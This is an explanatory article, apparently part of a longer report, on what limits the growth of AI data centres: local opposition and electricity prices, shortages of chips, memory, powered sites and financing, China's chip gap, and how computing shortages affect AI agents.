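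Brookings, a Washington think tank, expects local opposition to soon become the leading constraint on siting and approvals. It finds that people often care most about losing their way of life and control over their community's future, though electricity and water also matter. But electricity is the grievance that has spread furthest beyond the towns with projects. In Heatmap Pro polls, the share of people blaming data centres for higher electricity prices rose from 28% in summer 2025 to 53% a year later. The National Center for Energy Analytics' *Rising Electricity Rates* cites these polls but argues that the blame is misplaced.

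### What data centres do to electricity bills

A data centre can raise other people's electricity bills in two ways. In a wholesale market, every power plant running at a given time and place generally receives the price of the most expensive one needed. When a data centre's demand requires a costlier plant, buyers pay more for all their electricity. The utility may also have to build lines and substations, and it recovers the cost from customers through regulated charges.

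A new customer can also lower bills. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 TWh, so fixed costs are 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If a data centre buys another 2 TWh and the utility builds nothing, they fall to 8.3 cents. If serving the data centre adds $300 million a year in equipment costs, they rise to 10.8 cents.

In November 2026, Cheng Feng and Fengqi You of Cornell University published estimates in *Nature Energy* of how much data centres raised wholesale electricity prices on four US grids in 2025. According to Arshad, the increase was nearly 20% in the southern San Francisco Bay Area and almost 17% around Dallas–Fort Worth. Feng and You also estimated that data centres paid $3.12 billion, or 38%, of the $8.25 billion in infrastructure costs tied to their growth. The burden fell hardest on lower-income and rural households.

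The 38% depends on which costs the researchers attributed to data centres, because a new line usually serves other customers too. The remaining $5.1 billion is about 1% of what all Americans spend on electricity in a year, though the four grids serve only part of the country. Wholesale power makes up 30% to 50% of a household bill, so a 20% rise in wholesale prices would add 6% to 10% to the bill if suppliers passed all of it on.

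Other researchers have used different methods. *Who Pays for Growth?* (Meeks, Pless and colleagues, 2026) links the opening of data centres between 2010 and 2024 to the prices and investments of the utilities serving them. In *Processing Power* (2026), written for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, Kay, Reaser and Taylor modelled wholesale markets. *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a Harvard and University of Pennsylvania study of 385 data centres and 42 utilities, which estimated what prices would have been without the new data centres. EPRI (2026) used utility costs and state-level prices.

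| Study | What it covers | Estimated effect of data centres |
|---|---|---|
| EPRI | US retail prices, 2015–2024 | Slightly lower |
| Meeks and colleagues | US household prices, 2010–2024 | 2.1% higher |
| Nordqvist | Household prices at 42 utilities, 2020–2025 | 0.17 cents per kWh higher, about 4% of the total rise |
| Kay and colleagues | US wholesale prices, by 2025 | 6.9% higher, and 15% in Northern Virginia |
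| Feng and You | Wholesale prices, 2025 | Nearly 20% higher in the southern Bay Area |
| Zhou and colleagues | Texas household prices, 2030 | 1.64 cents per kWh higher |

The EPRI finding on prices comes from Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Have Data Centers Caused Electricity Rate Increases?* (2026), and the Dallas figures come from EconoTimes' *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%* (2026).

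Most of these results agree more closely than they seem to. A 6.9% rise in wholesale prices would add about 2% to 3.5% to a household bill, in line with the estimate from Meeks and colleagues. They found smaller effects where utilities made fuller use of their equipment, the mechanism EPRI emphasises. EPRI's utility funders benefit from growing demand, but its conclusion is plausible for years when much of the grid had spare capacity.

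Data centres explain only a small part of the rise in Americans' electricity bills so far. Average electricity prices roughly tracked inflation from 2019 to 2024, then rose faster in 2025 for reasons that varied by region, according to the literature review *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*.

Data centres' effect on electricity prices will probably grow. The 1.64 cents in the Texas model is about 9% of the average US household price in July 2026. That estimate covers only May to October and ranges from 1.28 to 2.26 cents depending on the weather. Zhou and colleagues assume that developers finish all 371 announced projects, which total 38.9 GW. Nationally, a study reported by Fortune (2026) projects that wholesale costs will rise by 6% to 29% by 2030, mainly because of data centres.

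### Promises to pay

More than 300 organisations have joined the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, and Microsoft says it will seek electricity rates that cover its power and the infrastructure it needs. Anthropic has promised to pay for the grid upgrades its data centres require and to cover any price increases they cause. EconoTimes notes that the company announcements don't include before-and-after figures for household bills. In a Carnegie Endowment (2026) discussion, Noah Gordon calls the White House-backed pledges vague and points to a proposed national fund through which the big technology companies would pay the full cost of their infrastructure.

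Special tariffs are easier to enforce than pledges. The Ohio utility AEP makes new data centres pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, according to the World Resources Institute. This protects other customers if a data centre turns out smaller than planned.

But paying for grid upgrades wouldn't remove most of the increase that Zhou and colleagues project, because wholesale prices account for 68% of it and transmission charges for 32%. Anthropic's promise covers both in principle, but it depends on an estimate of what prices would have been without its data centres, and researchers already disagree about that. Building gas plants beside the data centres works better in the model, cutting the total increase from 1.64 to 0.92 cents.

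Data centre developers could afford to compensate Texas households for higher electricity prices. Those households use roughly 170 TWh a year, so an extra 1.64 cents per kWh all year would cost them about $2.8 billion. Divided among 38.9 GW of data centres, that is $72 million per gigawatt, compared with revenue of about $20 billion per gigawatt a year at the H100 rental price.

### Ways round a refusal

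Developers can pay the community directly. The environmental group NRDC, in *Hyperscalers Should Put Community Investment First*, recommends paying for insulation, heat pumps, home solar panels and batteries, which would lower bills and free some grid capacity at peak times. Jobs are a weaker offer because, according to Brookings, the employment benefits are often overstated. Money may do little for residents whose main objection is losing farmland or control over what happens nearby.

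Former power plant sites already have industrial land and transmission lines. At Homer City in Pennsylvania, developers plan a $10 billion gas plant and data centre on the site of a demolished coal plant, according to Dollars & Sense's *The High Costs of the Cloud* (2026). Neighbours may accept this more readily than a campus on farmland, but such sites are limited in number, and their new owners still need turbines.

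The federal government owns more than a quarter of US land, and local zoning generally doesn't apply to its own projects there. In July 2025, the Department of Energy selected four of its sites for AI data centres and power plants, in Idaho, Kentucky, South Carolina and Tennessee. These sites have been used for nuclear work and already have power lines. Most other federal land is in the West, and much of it has the same problem as Childress.

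Companies can also build abroad, and Morgan Stanley expects some to do so. They may still face opposition or delay there, as Google did in Chile and developers have in Amsterdam and Dublin, where the grids are full.

### How much capacity refusals remove

A town's ban usually moves a project elsewhere, because the ban doesn't apply in the next county and developers often pursue several sites at once. The town's residents may avoid the noise and the loss of farmland, but they can still pay higher wholesale electricity prices if the data centre opens on the same grid. In the Texas model, building only a quarter of the announced capacity produces about 60% of the wholesale price increase that building all of it would.

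A developer who is refused permission at the end of 2026 and has no second site may need 12 to 36 months to prepare one, then 18 to 30 months to build. The data centre would open between mid-2029 and mid-2032. Refusals can therefore reduce the capacity running in 2030 even if every project eventually goes ahead somewhere.

The loss is probably modest so far. If opponents blocked a fifth of 40 GW that developers haven't started building, and developers moved half of the blocked capacity to other sites in time, the US would have 4 GW less in 2030, about 6% of the growth Goldman expected. Projects already under construction are much safer, and they make up most of what will open in the next two years.

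State governments could quickly increase the amount of capacity delayed. Virginia has 37.5 GW of planned data centres, so a two-year statewide moratorium there could delay far more than all 40 of the November votes. Developers would also find Virginia's power lines and fibre harder to replace than a single site in an Ohio town.

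## Which limit sets the pace

A data centre may be waiting for a permit, a transformer and electricians at the same time, and the longest of these delays determines when it opens. Total AI capacity is limited in a similar way, but it also depends on how many chips factories can make, how much money developers can raise and how much customers will pay.

### When the scarcest input changes

Suppose AI capacity takes chips, powered buildings and money in fixed proportions. It then equals the smallest amount that any of them allows:

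capacity = smallest of (chips, powered buildings, money)

A powered building here is a site that already has its electricity, equipment, workers and permits. The numbers below are invented, and each shows how many gigawatts of data centres an input could support.

| Step | Chips | Powered buildings | Money | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 12 GW | 10 GW | 15 GW | 10 GW |
| Add 4 GW of buildings | 12 GW | 14 GW | 15 GW | 12 GW |
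| Add 5 GW of chips | 17 GW | 14 GW | 15 GW | 14 GW |
| Add 3 GW of buildings | 17 GW | 17 GW | 15 GW | 15 GW |

Buildings limit capacity at first. Adding 4 GW of them raises capacity by only 2 GW, because there are only enough chips for 12 GW. A company selling powered sites could charge a lot in the first row and much less in the second, where 2 GW of buildings are empty.

A Stanford University course page applies the same idea and names energy as the current bottleneck, because energy capacity grows 15% a year and chip production grows 45%. But growth rates can't identify the scarcest input without the starting amounts. In the first row of the table, buildings could be growing faster than chips and still be scarcer.

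In practice, the proportions aren't fixed. At $5 billion per gigawatt, off-grid plants for another 2 GW would cost $10 billion, which would otherwise pay for only about 0.2 GW of complete data centres. More efficient chips also allow more computing in the same buildings with the same power.

Paying more doesn't always bring new power plants soon enough, though. *AI for AI* (Crosier, Onghai and Sircar, 2026) reports that PJM's July 2026 auction attracted only about 525 MW of new resources for 2028–29, while forecast demand for that year had risen by about 2 GW. In the paper's model, each plant a developer completes lowers the price its other plants receive, so the developer can earn more by stopping before supply catches up. An AI company building a plant for its own chips has less reason to stop, because it earns its money from computing.

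### Epoch AI's 2024 comparison

In 2024 Epoch AI published the first full comparison of the limits on AI growth through 2030, examining how large a single training run could become. For each input, Epoch AI projected the supply, estimated how much of it one developer could get, and calculated how many operations that share would allow in a run of two to nine months.

The study measures chips in H100-equivalents, which count each chip by its computing power relative to Nvidia's H100. Latency here means the minimum time a model needs to process each batch of training data. Many batches must be processed one after another, so beyond some point extra chips can't shorten the training run.

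| Limit | Projected supply for 2030 | Largest training run, in operations |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | not a supply | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The study concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, about 10,000 times as many as GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by 2030. Power was likely to be the first limit and chips the second. Estimates of the data limit varied most, because the researchers were unsure how much usable image, video and audio data existed and how far it could improve a model's reasoning. They left out AI-generated data, which might raise that limit. Latency would constrain only much larger runs.

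Epoch AI thought power might be easier to expand than chip production, since many companies can build power plants but few can make advanced chips. The US has also expanded power on a large scale before, adding a net 250 GW of gas capacity between 2000 and 2010.

For power, the study assumed that US data-centre capacity would grow from 40 to 90 GW by 2030. Other uses would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI, up from 3 GW. The total still looks reasonable, since it falls near the middle of EPRI's range of 56 to 132 GW. The AI figure was too low, since Epoch AI now expects American AI data centres to need 20 to 30 GW by late 2027. They could therefore reach the study's 2030 figure more than two years early.

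The chip assumptions were also cautious. The study projected that production would grow by 30% to 100% a year and calculated that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would require a world supply of about 100 million H100-equivalents. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, and the total had tripled in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If the total kept tripling each year, it would pass 100 million in mid-2027, or in spring 2028 if it only doubled.

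The ranking applies less directly to running agents than to training. Data and latency matter much less for agents, because people's agents can run on separate chips in many places, while a training run has to coordinate all its chips and find enough data. Power, chips and money matter for both. Developers haven't followed the study's trend, which would put the largest training runs of 2026 at about 8 × 10²⁶ operations. Most Claude models released that year were trained with fewer than 10²⁶.

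### Buildings without chips, or chips without buildings

Several signs can help to tell which input is scarcest.

| Sign | If chips are scarcest | If powered buildings are scarcest | If customers are scarcest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle chips | Few | Many, waiting for a building | Many, installed but underused |
| Price of computing time | Rises | Rises | Falls |
| Price of powered sites | Falls as sites stand empty | Rises | Falls |
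| Chip makers' orders | Full | Customers postpone deliveries | Customers cancel |

Supply limited growth more than demand did in 2026. Epoch AI estimated that GPU rental prices had risen about 30% by May. In July, Microsoft said that demand for its cloud service, Azure, exceeded capacity even though it had added a gigawatt in one quarter, according to eWeek's *Microsoft AI Power Bottleneck Raises Risks for Azure Growth* (2026). *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B, beating expectations* (Bishop, 2026) reported that Azure's revenue grew by 48% in the September quarter. These signs are consistent with a shortage of either chips or buildings.

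The best-known evidence for buildings as a limit comes from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who spoke in a late 2025 podcast of "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in", as Benzinga reported. Notebookcheck's *The GPU war is over* took this as confirmation that the chip shortage had ended. Gillett also quotes the heads of Nvidia, Meta and OpenAI on power as a limit, although Nvidia has an obvious interest in saying that the bottleneck isn't chips.

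By August 2026 the evidence from Microsoft was harder to interpret. A Guardian investigation estimated that the company had about 2.2 million AI chips installed. International Business Times' *Microsoft Is Significantly Behind Its Own Targets For AI Chip Deployment* (2026) attributed the low number to scarce chips, while eWeek took it as a sign that Microsoft lacked powered buildings. Microsoft rejected the Guardian's estimates. Even if the count is right, it doesn't show which shortage was responsible, because either one would leave the company with fewer chips running. Computing power can also grow while the chip count stays flat, if newer chips replace older ones.

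A large stock of uninstalled chips would be better evidence. In *Where're All The AI Chips?*, Zitron (2026) estimated in September that more than $200 billion of GPUs were sitting in warehouses. That would equip 5 to 7 GW of data centres, at $28 billion to $38 billion of computing equipment per gigawatt.

But Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter ending in October, up 110% in a year, so $200 billion is less than two quarters of sales at that rate. Epoch AI thinks chips start work one or two quarters after sale, so even Zitron's estimate might be mostly chips awaiting installation. It would be a clearer sign that buildings are late if the stock of uninstalled chips kept growing faster than sales.

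Nvidia's orders suggest a chip shortage, or at least that customers fear one. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the company's commitments to suppliers and customers had reached $540 billion by November, and that it planned to change its prices for the next financial year because of rising costs. *Microsoft Taps AMD For At Scale AI CPU And GPU Clusters* (Prickett Morgan, 2026) reports that Microsoft has also turned to Nvidia's rival AMD for large clusters. A company worried about future supply may buy chips before it has anywhere to put them, so order books can be full while chips sit idle.

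The chip shortage is mainly in memory and packaging, the step that joins a processor to its high-bandwidth memory. In 2024 Epoch AI found that these were limiting production, rather than the silicon wafers that chips are made from. Packaging requires specially trained staff and complex equipment from many suppliers. Memory makers had nearly sold out of high-bandwidth memory until 2026 and were converting ordinary memory production lines to make more.

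Memory was still scarce in 2026, when the IEA called it a binding constraint on server production. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, expects memory and the fabrication of processors to limit AI by 2030 but thinks the US can add enough power, according to the summary *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*.

Prices for powered sites are mostly private, but one deal suggests how much running capacity is worth. In the spring, Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for xAI's Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. If the whole price were for Colossus 1, Anthropic would be paying about $5.70 per chip-hour, more than twice the $2.40 that H100s rented for in May 2025. The true rate is lower because the price also covers the chips in Colossus 2. It includes both chips and power, so we can't tell from it which was scarcer.

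AI data centres worldwide grew by perhaps 14 GW in 2026, based on rough estimates of 30 GW at the start of the year and 44 GW in December. Analysts cited by the IEA think there is enough memory for about 25 GW of servers a year through 2027. Powered buildings therefore look like a tighter limit than memory in 2026, though not by a wide margin given how uncertain the 44 GW estimate is. If builders increased their yearly additions by half each year, they would add 21 GW in 2027 and 32 GW in 2028. Memory would become the tighter limit in 2028 unless new factories opened in time.

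### Whether money will run out first

Anthropic announced a $50 billion expansion plan in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind the expansion and concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit.

About $34.5 billion of the debt pays for more than 1 GW of Google's AI chips, called TPUs. A separate company borrows the money, buys the equipment and leases it to Anthropic for five years, and Anthropic's payments repay the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can recover money from the equipment. Broadcom, which profits from sales of these systems, covers much of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt.

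| Part of the debt | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's support |
|---|---|---|---|
| First to be repaid | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US government bonds | Yes |
| Also repaid early | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| Last to be repaid | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

The last row is the most informative because those investors lent $4.5 billion without Broadcom's protection. If the $24 billion part had also carried 8.5% interest, Anthropic's side of the deal would have cost another $660 million a year. That is about 3% of what a gigawatt of computing could earn at the H100 rental price.

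The buildings are financed in a similar way. Five project companies borrowed about $15.2 billion to build 1.43 GW of capacity for Fluidstack, a cloud company that will sublease it to Anthropic. Google backs the rent in case Fluidstack stops paying. Epoch AI points out that using several developers let Anthropic obtain more sites with power and permits at the same time.

Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $47 billion by May 2026, and few other borrowers can offer lenders growth like that or a guarantee from Google. In an article introducing a panel of executives from three smaller cloud companies, The Information describes capital, rather than computing, as the primary bottleneck. Capital may limit small cloud companies even if a shortage of powered buildings limits the largest AI developers.

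Money could also become scarce for the largest companies later in the decade. Epoch AI calculated in June that the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Total AI investment was approaching $1 trillion a year. Epoch AI estimates that once the leading developers can no longer take a larger share of the world's chips, spending would have to more than double each year for their computing to grow fourfold a year. Doubling every year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring spending to $8 trillion in 2030, more than the US federal government now spends in a year.

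Microsoft's capital spending was $45.2 billion in the September quarter, below its forecast of more than $50 billion. This suggests the company isn't short of money, but late deliveries or the timing of leases could explain the gap.

### Whether agents will earn enough

The case against continued growth is that agents may never earn enough to justify the spending. If equipment and buildings last an average of five years, $1 trillion of investment costs $200 billion a year to replace, before electricity, staff and interest. Epoch AI's latest figures for Anthropic's and OpenAI's annualised revenues total about $72 billion, roughly a third of that replacement cost. Another year of investment at the same level adds another $200 billion to the annual cost.

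This comparison is a little unfair, because the same investment also serves advertising, other cloud customers and other AI companies. Revenue is also growing quickly, and Anthropic's rose about fivefold in five months. But revenue in 2029 may still not be enough to pay for chips ordered in 2027.

Nadella accepts part of the argument. He told CNN in July that unless AI brings broad economic growth, "we're not going to have this movie end well" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN*). Some large customers were already struggling with their bills after AI companies began charging by the token instead of by the user, according to International Business Times.

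Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) explains that developers also have to reserve capacity before they know how much customers will want. If demand growth slowed just as several years of orders arrived, a shortage could turn into a surplus within about a year.

Microsoft's contracted backlog stood at $677 billion at the end of September, up 73% in a year (EconoTimes' *Microsoft Posts 19% Revenue Growth as Azure Expands 48%* (2026)). But a cloud company's backlog can include promises from AI developers whose ability to pay depends on their own future revenue.

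### China has the power but not the chips

China generates more than twice as much electricity as the US, but American export controls restrict its access to advanced chips. China's case can therefore help show how far plentiful power makes up for a shortage of chips.

Power can partly make up for worse chips. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimates that matching 100,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips might take 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C, along with more energy and more complicated engineering.

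The same pattern appears at Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia. The site has about 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 MW of IT load, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is about 14% of the IT load of Colossus 2 but 7% of the computing capacity, so the site gets roughly half as much computing from each megawatt. Epoch AI expects the site's power to double by early 2028 while its computing capacity rises by about three quarters.

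But more power doesn't help China without chips to run. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026. As Chinese production grows, that should fall to 11 times in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly 3 times to 9. Multiplying the two gives a total gap in computing power of about 200 times in 2026 and 100 times in 2028. The gap would only halve, even with Huawei's memory shortage much reduced, because the performance of each chip would start to limit Huawei instead.

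Chinese developers have two other ways to get around the shortage. The first is to import chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing power than its own factories could supply until at least 2028 or 2029. The article argues for keeping export controls, but a country with enough domestic chips probably could not gain so much from imports.

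The second option is to use less computing. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that efficient open models are spreading and that some popular ones have begun to run on Chinese chips. But according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, buggy software and poor documentation make Chinese chips harder to use, so developers still prefer Western chips when they can get them.

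China's experience suggests that solving the American power problem would help only until chips ran short. Developers also seem to adapt to whichever input is scarce. Chinese companies make up for weaker chips by using more electricity, while American companies buy chips that do more with each watt.

### How a shortage reaches agents

A limit on total AI capacity doesn't limit agents by the same amount, because computing can shift to them from other uses. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used only 15% to 20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. Much of the rest ran other companies' models or systems that recommend posts and advertisements.

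If the two companies had a 20% share and quadrupled their computing each year while the world's total tripled, their share would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% in five. Until then, agents could grow faster than data-centre capacity. Afterwards, their growth would depend much more on new buildings, new chips and efficiency.

The simplest way for a company to share out scarce computing is to limit use. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's customers were running into usage limits and outages, and some business customers left for competitors, according to Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026). Agents were part of the cause because their heaviest users need so much computing. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* explains that these limits fall mostly on monthly subscriptions, because someone who uses AI ten times as much costs the provider about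 ten times as much but pays the same fee.

Companies can also send easier requests to smaller models. ChatGPT's automatic mode chooses a model for each question, and Anthropic made its smaller Sonnet model the default. This probably saves less on agents than on chat, because a weaker model may need more attempts at a long task.

Charging by the token limits agents to work that users think is worth the price. If an agent task costs $5 and saves an engineer an hour, a company will probably still run it at $10. Someone who uses an agent to sort holiday photos may stop if the price doubles. Higher prices therefore favour business software over experiments and personal use, even if total agent activity keeps growing.

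Cloud companies also decide which customers get chips first. According to Stanciuc, Microsoft executives said in July that the company served its own Copilot assistant before Azure customers, while raising its cloud sales targets by 30%. Holmes, Gardizy and Palazzolo report in *Microsoft Tightens Grip on GPUs, Pressuring AI Customers* that cloud companies diverted GPUs to internal teams and larger customers, leaving start-ups to pay more for the remaining servers. A small company building an agent may therefore face a shortage that hardly affects users of Microsoft's agents.

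AI developers can also move chips from training and research to serving customers. If a developer uses 60% of its chips for training and research and 40% for customers, moving a quarter of the training and research chips raises the capacity for customers by 37.5%. This can take weeks, while a new power line takes years, but it slows work on the next model. The Colossus 1 deal moved computing capacity between companies, from a developer with spare chips to one with more customers than it could serve.

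Agents can also adapt to a shortage better than chatbots can. A chatbot user wants a reply within seconds, but an agent preparing a report for the morning can wait until midnight, when fewer people are using the same chips.
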